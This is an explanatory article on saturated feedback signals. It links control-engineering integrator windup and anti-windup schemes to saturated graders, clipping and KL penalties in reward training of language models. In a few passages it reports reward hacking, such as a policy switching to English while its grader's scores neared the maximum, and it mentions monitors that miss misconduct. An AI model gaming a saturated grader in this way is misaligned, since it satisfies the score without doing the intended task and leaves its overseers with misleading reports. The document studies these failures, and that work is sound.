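# What happens when optimizers push against saturated feedback signals

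## Feedback loops, reward training and saturation

A feedback signal is saturated when it has reached the limit of its range and no longer changes with the thing it measures. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows 150 for both a 160-kilogram person and a 200-kilogram person. Control engineers, who design thermostats, autopilots and chemical plant regulators, have studied saturation for decades. It now also occurs in AI training, where developers use an automatic grader to score a model's answers and then adjust the model toward the answers that scored well. The grader usually has a maximum score.

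In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out the reasoning for a coding problem, and a second, frozen model turned that reasoning into a program. In one variant, an off-the-shelf language model graded the reasoning against a ten-point rubric. Its scores were clearly saturated. Of 600 graded samples logged during training, 573 received full marks and the average was 9.9 out of 10, but training continued.

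Half of the reward depended on how the finished program performed when run. The other half was the rubric score multiplied by the amount the reasoning had raised the second model's success rate. Nearly every rubric score was at its maximum, so multiplying by it changed almost nothing. The resulting system solved 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with a grader trained for the job and 52.3% with no grading of the reasoning. Han and colleagues attribute this result to both saturation and poor calibration, but their comparison does not separate the two effects.

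### The parts of a feedback loop

Cruise control in a car is an example of feedback. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course give the standard names: the plant is the system under control (the car), the sensor measures the quantity of interest (the speedometer), the actuator acts on the plant (the throttle), and the controller turns sensor readings into commands for the actuator. The driver chooses a setpoint, say 20 metres per second. The error is the setpoint minus the measured speed. When the car slows on a hill, the error grows, the controller opens the throttle, and the speed recovers, all without a map of the hills. A thermostat works the same way, with a room, a thermometer and a boiler.

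Most industrial controllers compute their command from the error with one formula, which Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, write as

u(t) = kp · e(t) + ki · ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + kd · de(t)/dt

Here u is the command to the actuator, e is the error, and kp, ki and kd are fixed numbers called gains. The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term to the sum of all past errors. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to extrapolating the error a short way into the future. The terms' initials give the controller its name, PID. A survey quoted by Åström and Murray covered more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, and found that 97% of those that regulate a process use this formula. Many omit the derivative term, but few omit the integral term.

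Proportional action alone stops short of the setpoint. In the book's simple model, a car holds 20 m/s on a flat road with the throttle about 17% open. On a 4° slope it needs more throttle to hold that speed, but a proportional controller supplies the extra only while there is an error. With a gain of 0.5, the model settles about 1 m/s too slow. A higher gain reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In another of the book's examples, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and the system is unstable at a gain of 8.

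Integral action removes the steady error if the system settles, meaning that the command and the error both approach constant values. If the error settled at a nonzero value, its running sum would grow without limit, and so would the command, so the system would not have settled. Åström and Murray point out that this argument needs no model of the plant, only the existence of a resting point.

In this case, the sum is also the distance the car has fallen behind one that never slowed. With an integral gain of 0.1, the model car climbs the slope at exactly 20 m/s once the sum reaches about 5 metres, and the sum then holds the throttle open. On a hill too steep for the engine, the throttle reaches its limit but the sum keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

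### Training a model on a score

Reward training is also a loop. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The policy samples outputs for a prompt, a grader scores them, and a training procedure called the optimizer changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The process then repeats with the next batch. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a language model with a rubric, or a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments.

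People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or put a number on one, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a raw score r and takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

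P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and when A leads by 3 points, it predicts that A wins about 95% of the time. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. The raw scores therefore have no natural zero, and the model sets no upper limit on them. A developer can add a limit by clipping the score, passing it through a sigmoid, or replacing it with a rubric that has a fixed maximum.

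A learned reward model is imperfect, and a policy that chases its scores too hard may drift toward outputs on which it is wrong. The common safeguard is a KL penalty. The optimizer maximizes

average score − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before reward training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as they part. The constant τ sets the price of moving away. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution for the ideal case: the best policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference by e^(r/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. It follows that two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had before training.

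In practice, most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the score a prompt should earn, and uses that prediction as a baseline. An output's advantage is its score minus the baseline. PPO raises the output's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a clip that limits the size of each step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, takes their average score as the baseline, and scales the differences by the group's spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, notes that PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes.

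The policy corresponds to the plant, the grader to the sensor and the optimizer to the controller, but the analogy fails in one important place because ordinary reward training has no setpoint. Cruise control aims at a set speed, such as 20 m/s, and a sensible designer picks a speedometer on which that speed falls well inside the scale. An optimizer that aims only at a higher score pushes the reading toward the end of the scale for as long as it succeeds. Saturation in reward training may therefore simply result from a successful run, whereas in a car it suggests a poor choice of sensor.

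Some training systems have a real setpoint. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a policy on rubric scores and aim to set aside the 20% of answer groups whose scores differ least. After each step, they adjust the cut-offs in proportion to the gap between the actual share set aside and that target. They call this proportional control, but it is integral action by the formula above, because each adjustment is added to the previous cut-off, making the cut-off a running sum of errors. They also keep the cut-offs between 0 and 1, so this sum cannot grow forever.

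### What saturation means

Suppose a signal s depends on an input x, and let L and U be the lowest and highest values s can take. The signal is saturated at x when s is at or near one of these limits and changing x to push s further toward that limit has little or no effect on s.

The simplest case is the hard limit:

sat(x) = L if x < L; x if L ≤ x ≤ U; U if x > U

The slope is 1 inside the limits, so a change in x changes the output by the same amount, and 0 outside them. A throttle and a clipped reward both behave roughly like this.

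The sigmoid saturates gradually. If s = σ(x), its slope is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as s approaches 0 or 1.

| Raw score x | Signal s = σ(x) | Slope s(1 − s) | Rise in s from one more raw point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | about 0.045 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | about 0.0025 | 0.0016 |

The signal's sensitivity is proportional to s(1 − s), so it is about a hundred times lower at a raw score of 6 than at 0. Liu and colleagues show that the information a reward model gains from one more human comparison is proportional to the same factor, so a pair of answers on which nearly everyone agrees adds very little information.

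A hard limit gives every input beyond it the same value, so no later calculation on the signal can recover their order. A sigmoid preserves the order but shrinks the gaps, so it could be undone with exact arithmetic and a noiseless grader. Real graders are noisy, however, and if repeated scores for the same answer vary by 0.01, a gain of 0.0016 is hard to distinguish from noise.

A grader that gives only whole marks has no useful slope, so saturation has to be defined by finite changes. The grader is saturated when an answer gets clearly better or worse and the mark stays at 10. This differs from coarse marking, where a grader may give 6 to two answers of slightly different quality but a large enough improvement still earns a 7, whereas no improvement can raise a mark of 10.

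A score of 10 out of 10 can mean either that the answer satisfies the whole rubric or that the grader missed a fault. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives an example from machine translation. A Chinese restaurant notice offered all dishes at 75% of the usual price. One translation read "25% off" and the other "75% off". A strong language model gave both translations 10 out of 10 when it graded them separately. When it graded them side by side, it gave the correct one 10 and the wrong one 1. A 100-point scale would probably not have helped when the translations were graded separately, because the model had overlooked the error.

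Researchers measure saturation in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues measure the share of outputs that receive the maximum score. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded translations one at a time, that share ranged from 28% to 64% across seven test sets. Chen and colleagues measure how often eight answers to the same prompt all receive the same score. This happened in 24.5% of 32,653 groups, mostly among high-scoring answers. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

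The two measures can differ widely. If a grader used alone gave full marks to 95.5% of answers, as in the case Han and colleagues logged, and the answers were independent, every answer would get full marks in about 69% of groups of eight. Answers to an easy prompt tend to succeed together, so the real share would probably be higher.

Saturation can also develop during a training run. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, and the share of those ties at the maximum score rose from 65% to 85%. Other graders give high scores from the start. *CogEvol* (2026) reports that a model grading educational web pages drifted toward the top of a five-point scale when its instructions did not describe an ordinary page or a good one.

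A grader can be accurate on a fixed test and still have these problems. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader with 8 billion parameters that did well on a fixed bank of answers but gave nearly constant scores within each of eight groups sampled late in training. A grader with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more and produced the better policy. Eight groups is a small sample, but the mismatch has a plausible explanation. The proportions of good and bad answers in a fixed bank stay the same, while a policy in training produces more and more of the kind of answer its grader already scores highly.

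### Three questions about saturated signals

Saturation raises three questions that are worth keeping apart, because evidence on one settles little about the others.

One concerns blind spots, which are differences that matter but don't change the signal. In the restaurant notice, for example, a correct price and a wrong one received the same mark. Blind spots are more serious when the saturated signal comes from a monitor, a system that scores a model's behavior for signs of misconduct.

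A plateau is a set of outputs or policies that all receive the same or nearly the same score. It may be harmless if everything on it is good. If it also contains bad outputs, the scores give the optimizer no reason to avoid them, and the policy may settle on outputs that score well without doing what the grader was meant to reward, which is known as reward hacking. Yang and colleagues used a grader that scored each response separately, and saw scores climb close to the maximum early in training while the policy began answering in English when the task called for other languages. The same problem appeared with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which has no maximum score, so the ceiling can't fully explain it.

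The last question is whether internal variables keep growing during saturation. On a hill too steep for the car to hold its speed, a cruise controller keeps adding to its stored error even though the throttle is fully open. Training systems also store running quantities, including the network's parameters and, in some designs, an adjustable penalty for breaking a constraint. Whether any of these keeps growing while its signal is stuck depends on how the system updates it, and a flat score can instead stop learning.

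## Integrator windup and how engineers prevent it

Integrator windup can occur whenever a controller with integral action drives a physical actuator, because every physical actuator has a limit. For example, a valve cannot open more than fully, and a motor has a top speed. Sensors have limits too, but a saturated sensor causes a different fault by making the error itself wrong.

Åström and Murray describe how windup develops. The controller commands more than the actuator can deliver, and the actuator stays at its limit. New measurements still change the command, but they no longer change what the plant receives, so the feedback loop is in effect open. The error usually persists, so the growing integral moves the command further past the limit. When the error later changes sign, the integral starts to fall, but the actuator doesn't move until the integral has lost most of what it gained beyond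 the limit. Meanwhile, the plant keeps receiving full action that it no longer needs, and it overshoots.

In the book's simulation, a car under cruise control meets a 6° slope at 5 seconds. At full throttle, the engine is only slightly stronger than gravity. The car slows, then creeps back to its 20 m/s setpoint at 25 seconds. By then the integral is so large that the throttle stays fully open and the car overshoots. It settles at 40 seconds.

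Heating systems that shut down at night have the same problem. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) simulates a controller that stays switched on from 22:00 to 06:00 while the heating is off, with a setpoint of 21 °C. For eight hours it adds up an error it cannot correct. After the restart, the stored sum holds the valve fully open. The room overshoots by more than 6 °C and hasn't recovered when the simulation ends. A correction called back-calculation keeps the overshoot below 0.5 °C, and so does switching the controller off along with the heating.

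Windup appeared early in chemical plants, according to Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback*. Operators filled a reactor with cold material while the temperature controller was on but the steam supply was shut. These controllers stored the integral as air pressure in a bellows, which rose to the full supply pressure. As a result, when the steam came on, the control valve stayed wide open and the temperature overshot. In robotics, where large setpoint steps and changing loads are common, *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) calls windup "a routine operating condition".

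### A worked example

A small system shows where the delay comes from. Let y be the plant's output, u the action it receives, r the setpoint and I the controller's stored value. A prime marks the value one step later.

y′ = 0.9y + 0.1u

I′ = I + 0.1(r − y)

u = I, limited to the range from −1 to 1

When u is constant, the output y settles at u, so it can't settle above 1. Suppose y and I both start at 0, and the setpoint r is 2 for 50 steps and then drops to 0.5. The output can't reach the first setpoint but can easily reach the second.

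| Step | r | y | I | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 6.30 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.80 | 1 |
| 156 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.003 | 1 |
| 157 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

The actuator reaches its limit at step 6. The output then approaches 1 and the error approaches 2 − 1 = 1, so the integral term I grows by about 0.1 per step and is 6.30 when the setpoint drops. The error is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and I falls by 0.05 per step. It must fall by 5.3 to return to the limit, so the actuator stays at full power for another 107 steps. The output first reaches 0.5 about 129 steps after the setpoint change, dips to 0.40, and stays within 0.05 of the setpoint from 154 steps after the change.

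The delay is the stored excess divided by the rate at which the new error removes it, so a smaller new error means a longer delay. If the setpoint had dropped only to 0.9, the integral term would have fallen by 0.01 per step, and the actuator would have stayed at its limit for about 530 steps.

Back-calculation adds one term to the controller:

I′ = I + 0.1(r − y) + 0.2(u − I)

While the actuator is within its range, u equals I and the new term is zero. When the actuator saturates, the term reduces I by a fifth of its excess over the limit at each step. The error still adds 0.1 per step, so I levels off near 1.5, where the excess is 0.5 and the two effects balance. When the setpoint drops, the actuator leaves its limit after 5 steps, and the output reaches 0.5 after about 28. The output still dips to about 0.40 because of the controller's ordinary tuning, which back-calculation doesn't change.

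### The classical schemes

Conditional integration stops the integral from changing while some condition holds. The condition may be that the actuator is saturated, that the error is large, or that the error would push the command further past the limit.

Clamping keeps the stored value, or the whole command, from passing the limit. Some engineers use "integrator clamping" to mean conditional integration, while others use it to mean a separate limit on the integral term. In *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, Sarhadi (2026) gives 50% to 80% of the actuator's capacity as typical values for that separate limit.

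Back-calculation corrects the integral in proportion to the difference between the action applied and the action commanded. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) calls it one of the earliest methods and traces it to a 1967 paper by Fertik and Ross. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, describe it as the most widely used in industry. With v for the command before the limit, e for the error, Ki for the integral gain and Ts for the time between steps, the update is

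I′ = I + Ki · Ts · e + (Ts/Tt) · (u − v)

The shorter the tracking time constant Tt, the faster the correction removes the excess. A very long Tt gives effectively no protection. In the worked example, Ts/Tt is 0.2, so Tt is 5 steps. If Tt equals Ts, the correction removes the whole excess in one step, which is the same as clamping the command.

The schemes give these results in the worked example:

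| Scheme | I when the setpoint drops | Further steps at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.30 | 107 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 5 steps | 1.51 | 5 |
| Conditional integration: freeze I only while the error pushes it further past the limit | 1.16 | 4 |
| Clamping I to the range from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Conditional integration: freeze I whenever the actuator is saturated | 1.16 | never leaves the limit |

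The last scheme fails because it freezes I at 1.16, just above the limit, when only a change in I could end the saturation. A controller with a proportional term usually leaves saturation, because that term responds directly to the new error. Åström and Murray use an exercise on a related rule, which integrates only while the error is small, to warn against adding such rules without careful analysis.

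### Why resetting too fast also hurts

Clamping looks best in the table, but the controller in that example has only an integral term. Most industrial controllers also have a proportional term, and a fast correction can then push the integral much too far.

For the same plant with v = 2e + I and the same integral gain of 0.1, a reachable setpoint of 0.8 gives a first error of 0.8. The proportional term alone then commands 1.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.6. An immediate correction subtracts this excess from the integral, leaving it at −0.52 after the step, even though the proportional term caused the excess. As soon as the output begins to rise, the proportional term shrinks and the command falls below the limit, although the plant is still far from the setpoint. The integral must then climb from −0.52 to the 0.8 needed to hold the output at the setpoint.

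After 7 steps, the output is 0.39 with the immediate correction and 0.52 with no protection. It comes within 0.05 of the setpoint after 59 steps with the correction and 34 without it. Saturation here is brief, so the unprotected integral never grows beyond what the plant will need, and the immediate correction only shortens a useful period at full power.

Correcting the integral immediately also makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose the integral has the right value and one bad measurement pushes the command 2 units past the limit. The correction takes 2 units off the integral, and the controller needs many steps to rebuild it. With Ts/Tt = 0.05, the same spike would remove only 0.1. *Lecture 7*, a set of slides from Lund University's control department, calls such a loss accidental reset. The derivative term makes accidental reset more likely because it amplifies rapid changes in the measurement.

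Caparroz and colleagues report a remedy from Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (1986) that puts a separate limit on the proportional and derivative terms before they enter the correction. This lets a designer use a short tracking time while disturbing the integral less.

### Which scheme works best

The usual rule of thumb sets the tracking time equal to the integral time, Ti = Kp/Ki, where Kp is the proportional gain. For controllers with a derivative term, the rule is √(Ti·Td), where Td is the derivative gain divided by Kp. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) instead uses a tracking time of 0.5 seconds, a tenth of the integral time, in its code for the car on the hill.

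Caparroz and colleagues tested the rule in simulation. They compared eight designs: back-calculation with four rules for choosing the tracking time (one of them the immediate correction, and one tested in two versions), conditional integration, and two hybrids of the methods. All the plants were first-order systems with a dead time (a delay before an action has any effect), and all the controllers had proportional and integral terms. They scored each design by the sum of the absolute errors over the run.

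No design was best in every case. For setpoint changes that saturate the actuator only briefly, the rule of thumb did best when the dead time was short and the controller aggressive. The immediate correction gave errors up to 65% larger because, as in the small example above, leaving the limit early leaves available power unused while the plant still needs it. When the dead time was as long as the plant's own time constant, every alternative that could be applied did better than the rule of thumb, by up to 7%.

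The differences were largest when the actuator could not reach the setpoint, as in the first 50 steps of the worked example. The rule of thumb was usually best in those cases, and when saturation was severe, a poor choice could make the error up to 15 times the optimum. The exceptions were mostly slow plants with short dead times and cautious controllers, where conditional integration cut the error by up to 25%.

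The result was different for disturbances, where an outside load pushes the actuator to its limit and later disappears, so full power is no longer appropriate. For plants with short dead times and low to moderate saturation, the rule of thumb was always the worst option. In one case, a better tracking time reduced the error by 38%.

Caparroz and colleagues therefore derived new rules for disturbances. They searched for the best tracking time over a wide range of conditions and fitted formulas to the results. One of these formulas needs no knowledge of how long the disturbance will last:

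Tt = α · Ti, with α = −0.3 − 0.63 · (λ/T) + 1.5 · R

T is the time constant of the plant, and λ is the time constant the designer wants for the controlled system, so a small λ/T means an aggressive controller. R, the saturation ratio, is the share of the required change in command that lies beyond the limit. If the formula gives less than Ts/Ti, the designer uses Tt = Ts, which makes the correction immediate.

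Suppose an actuator rests at 0, has a limit of 1 and would need to reach 2 to cancel the disturbance. Then R is 0.5. With λ/T = 0.2, the formula gives α = 0.32, so the tracking time should be about a third of the integral time. If the disturbance needed only 1.25, R would be 0.2, α would be negative, and the immediate correction would be best. A fuller rule also accounts for how long the disturbance lasts. If a designer can estimate only R, the recommended choice is the immediate correction when R is low and otherwise an α below a maximum that is always less than 1.

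The best tracking time was below the integral time for every disturbance they studied. An exercise by Åström and Murray shows that a tracking time below the integral time also guarantees a stable loop if the plant simply adds up its input. Neither result covers all plants. The new rules come from simulations of one family of plants and one kind of disturbance, and they don't apply to setpoint changes, where the old rule often did better.

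### Windup without an integrator

Any state stored in a controller can become inconsistent with what the actuator did. An integrator is the most obvious case because it keeps a running sum that does not decay. Sarhadi describes windup generally as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal states during saturation, and notes that slow or unstable internal dynamics can also cause it. Caparroz and colleagues include two other sources: filters on the derivative term, and feedforward paths, which compute part of the command directly from a measured disturbance. An adjustable penalty in AI training is also a running sum, so it can wind up too.

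Many advanced controllers contain an observer, a running simulation of the plant that estimates quantities no sensor measures. Suppose the controller commands 5 but the actuator can deliver only 1. If the observer receives the 5, its estimate drifts away from the plant's true state, and the controller bases its next command on that estimate. Engineers prevent this by sending the observer the limited value, either measured at the actuator or computed from a model of its limits.

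Åström and Rundqwist (1989), in *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It*, begin with a number of ad hoc schemes and then give a general procedure that unifies them. The Lund slides show how a procedure of this kind works for any linear controller. Let x be everything the controller stores. Its update and its command have the form

x′ = Fx + Gy

v = Cx + Dy

where F, G, C and D are fixed numbers or matrices. The designer rewrites the update as

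x′ = Fx + Gy + K(u − Cx − Dy)

The bracketed term is the applied action minus the commanded action. It is zero when the actuator is within its range, so the rewritten controller behaves exactly as before. When the actuator saturates, u is fixed, and the stored values evolve under F − KC instead of F. The designer chooses K so that old values decay under F − KC.

Back-calculation is the simplest case. The integrator in the worked example has F = 1, so it keeps its whole stored value from one step to the next. With C = 1 and K = 0.2, F − KC is 0.8, so during saturation the controller discards a fifth of its stored value at each step, and the stored value moves toward one that matches the actuator's output.

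Back-calculation also helps when a person takes over from an automatic controller. In manual mode, the automatic command has no effect on the plant, so the integral would drift. Åström and Murray use back-calculation to make the automatic command follow the manual one, so the plant's input doesn't jump when the operator switches back. Windup is harder to prevent in layered controllers, because an outer controller may keep integrating while an inner one is saturated. A common solution is to stop the outer integrator whenever the inner loop saturates.

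### Modern schemes and what their guarantees assume

The classical schemes work well in practice but usually lack a proof that the whole loop is stable. *Anti-windup design* (Tarbouriech and Turner, 2009) surveys the methods that engineers developed from the late twentieth century onward to provide such proofs in advance. *A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) describes two families, direct linear anti-windup and model recovery anti-windup. Both leave the original controller unchanged while the actuator is within its range.

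Direct linear anti-windup generalizes back-calculation. It passes the difference between commanded and applied action through an extra linear filter, which corrects the controller's stored values and its output. Standard software can find this filter by solving a set of constraints called linear matrix inequalities. A solution proves that the loop is stable and that its response to disturbances stays within a known bound.

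Model recovery anti-windup contains a copy of the plant. In the worked example, it would keep a number m, the difference between the output that an unlimited actuator would have produced and the real output:

m′ = 0.9m + 0.1(v − u)

Adding this to the plant's own equation gives

(y + m)′ = 0.9(y + m) + 0.1v

The sum y + m therefore behaves like a plant with no actuator limit. If the controller receives y + m instead of y, it calculates as if saturation had never happened. While the setpoint is 2, y + m approaches 2 and I stays near 2 instead of climbing to 6.30. When the setpoint drops, the actuator leaves its limit after about 6 steps. m must still return to zero, and here it shrinks by a tenth at each step once v and u agree again. For other plants, the scheme adds a further correction to the command, and choosing that correction is the main design problem.

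These proofs assume that the designer has a linear model of the plant and knows the actuator's limits. Proving stability from every starting state also requires a plant that is not unstable by itself. If the plant is unstable, the designer can prove stability only within some region of states. Tarbouriech and Turner cover both the global and the local case. A model that doesn't match the plant weakens either guarantee.

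Sarhadi found that typical modern methods did not suit the steering of a small underwater vehicle, because its heading does not tend to return to any particular value. The vehicle's rudder could turn at most 20° to either side and move at most 30° per second. In simulation, the ordinary controllers became unstable during large heading changes. Adding a classical correction with one extra gain made them stable, and they tracked about as well as model predictive control, which plans ahead under the limits and needs much more computation. One of the corrected controllers had no integral term and stored nothing. That loop's memory was in the rudder, which lagged behind its commands, and in the vehicle itself, so correcting what the controller stores can't fully explain the improvement.

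### The limit with an unstable plant

No anti-windup scheme can make an actuator stronger. This matters most for an unstable plant, which moves away from its resting point unless the controller acts. Consider

y′ = 1.1y + u, with u between −1 and 1

The strongest downward action, u = −1, gives y′ = 1.1y − 1, which is smaller than y only if y is below 10. At y = 10, this action holds the output in place. Above 10, the output rises under any controller, even one with perfect measurements and a perfect model, and its distance from 10 grows by at least 10% at each step. From y = 9, full downward action brings the output to zero in 25 steps. From y = 11, the same action only slows the rise, and the output passes 20 in 25 steps.

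For a plant y′ = ay + bu with a above 1, b positive and an actuator limited to the range −U to U, the boundary is at bU/(a − 1). A faster instability brings the boundary closer to zero. With a = 1.5 and b = U = 1, it is at 2. A steady disturbance can also bring it closer. If the disturbance adds 0.5 to y at each step in the first example, the boundary moves from 10 to 5.

Windup is much more dangerous near such a boundary. In the first worked example, the plant was stable, and the 107 steps at the limit caused only a delay. Suppose the unstable plant is at y = 9 and a wound-up integral holds u at +1 for a single step. The output becomes 1.1 × 9 + 1 = 10.9, and the plant can no longer recover. An anti-windup scheme can prevent that step, but only if it acts before the plant crosses the boundary.

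Stein (2003) writes in *Respect the unstable* that inadequate control of unstable systems has led to deaths. Sarhadi reports that Stein identified rate saturation, a limit on how fast an actuator can move, as a principal cause of the Chernobyl disaster and several aircraft crashes. Two accidents with the Swedish Gripen fighter and one with the American YF-22 helped prompt research on modern anti-windup.

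Engineers also try to keep the system away from the limit. Sarhadi gives a rule of thumb of holding about half of an actuator's capacity in reserve, and some designers slow down the setpoint so that the controller never commands more than the actuator can deliver. Both measures slow the system's response. In NASA's early flights of an F-104A, reported in 1961, a high gain saturated the yaw damper in both position and rate, making it completely ineffective at steadying the aircraft's nose from side to side. The motions were much smaller in later flights with a lower gain and twice the available rate.

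## Where saturation can occur in a training loop

In the F-104A, the yaw damper's actuator reached its limit. When the average score in a training run stops rising, the limit may be in the grader, the size of the updates or the model itself. A plot of the score looks much the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

### The optimizer as an integrator

The basic method for training a neural network is gradient descent. The gradient of a loss f shows how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, and the method moves every parameter a small step the other way:

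x_{k+1} = x_k − α · ∇f(x_k)

Here x_k stands for the parameters after k steps, and α sets the step size. Writing out all the steps gives

x_k = x_0 − α · [∇f(x_0) + ∇f(x_1) + … + ∇f(x_{k−1})]

The parameters are therefore their starting values minus a multiple of the sum of all past gradients, which is why Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, describe gradient descent as pure integral control. In their loop, the plant is the function that turns parameters into a gradient, and the controller is meant to bring that gradient to zero. The parameters that do so aren't known in advance, and neither is the throttle a cruise controller needs on a hill. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) also describes gradient descent this way.

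Many optimizers add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Hu and Lessard interpret it as a lag compensator, a standard control element that amplifies slow, persistent signals. If each step keeps 90% of the previous one, momentum amplifies these signals about tenfold.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a rival reading by An and colleagues, which treats plain gradient descent as proportional control and momentum as the source of integral action. In both readings, each step is proportional to the current gradient, and the parameters, which determine how the model behaves, are the sum of the steps.

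The boundary of the plant also varies. In the simple mapping, the plant is the policy alone. Under Hu and Lessard's boundary, the plant in reward training would also include the grader and the advantage calculation, because both lie between the parameters and the gradient. Stooke and colleagues treat the whole training algorithm as a plant with unknown dynamics and control it through an adjustable penalty. For windup, the useful boundary is the one that puts the relevant running sum inside the controller.

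### The grader at its limit

The coding grader that gave nearly every sample full marks was a saturated sensor. Engineers can test a sensor by changing its input by a known amount, and Han and colleagues ran a similar test on the kind of grader they trained to replace it. They made flawed versions of correct math solutions, with arithmetic slips, wrong units or missing cases. A saturated grader would have given both versions about the same score. The trained grader scored the original higher in 99% of 1,887 pairs, with averages of 0.93 for the originals and 0.27 for the flawed versions.

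Another test is to grade the same outputs in a different way. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 grade translations one at a time, it gave full marks to between 19% and 47% of them, depending on the test set. When it compared the same translations side by side, it gave full marks to between 3% and 13%, so much of the saturation came from the grading method.

A feedback signal can also be wrong without being saturated. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with a language model as judge. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts then abstained on 98% of new questions of that kind. The overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal this loss. A scoring scale with a wider range would not have corrected the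 judge's error.

### The update at its limit

In training, the counterpart of an actuator limit is a limit on how far an update can move the policy. PPO and GRPO usually impose one by clipping. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they compute ρ, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With advantage A and threshold ε, the token contributes

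min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the quantity that the optimizer maximizes. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, a positive advantage gives no incentive to raise ρ above 1 + ε, and a negative one gives no incentive to lower it below 1 − ε. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA used separate thresholds of 0.4 upward and 0.2 downward. For a token with a probability of 10%, the incentive therefore ends at 14% on the way up and at 8% on the way down.

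The next batch starts from the new probability, so clipping limits the rate of change, much as a rudder's mechanism limits how fast the rudder turns. With a relative increase of 40% per batch, the token's probability could pass 50% after five batches. Clipping also resembles a form of conditional integration, the anti-windup scheme that ignores an error only while the error pushes further past the limit. If ρ is above 1 + ε and the advantage is negative, the gradient still lowers ρ. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) argues that clipping discards useful gradients from rare tokens that help a model explore and from poor answers that the model should learn to avoid.

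A KL penalty against a fixed reference restricts the policy's total distance from that reference instead. The limit is soft, and the policy stops moving where the added penalty would cancel any further gain in score. NVIDIA's team found that in long runs the penalty could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. They periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's stored state. Validation scores worsened at the end of their first run and improved after a reset with the same setup, but the improvement could have come from the new reference, the cleared state, or both.

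*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a penalty that weakens on a schedule. The weakening penalty did better than a fixed one, and resets did better still. Both relax the limit on the policy, which suggests that the fixed penalty had been limiting the policy's improvement.

### The model at its limit

A policy may also have reached the best performance that its network can learn from its training data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how success on held-out problems grows with training compute C. They fitted the curve

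R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A here is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A larger model had a higher ceiling, as one would expect if the limit lies in the plant.

However, part of one apparent limit came from a numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model. The two computed slightly different token probabilities, which distorted ρ. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with a model of the same size.

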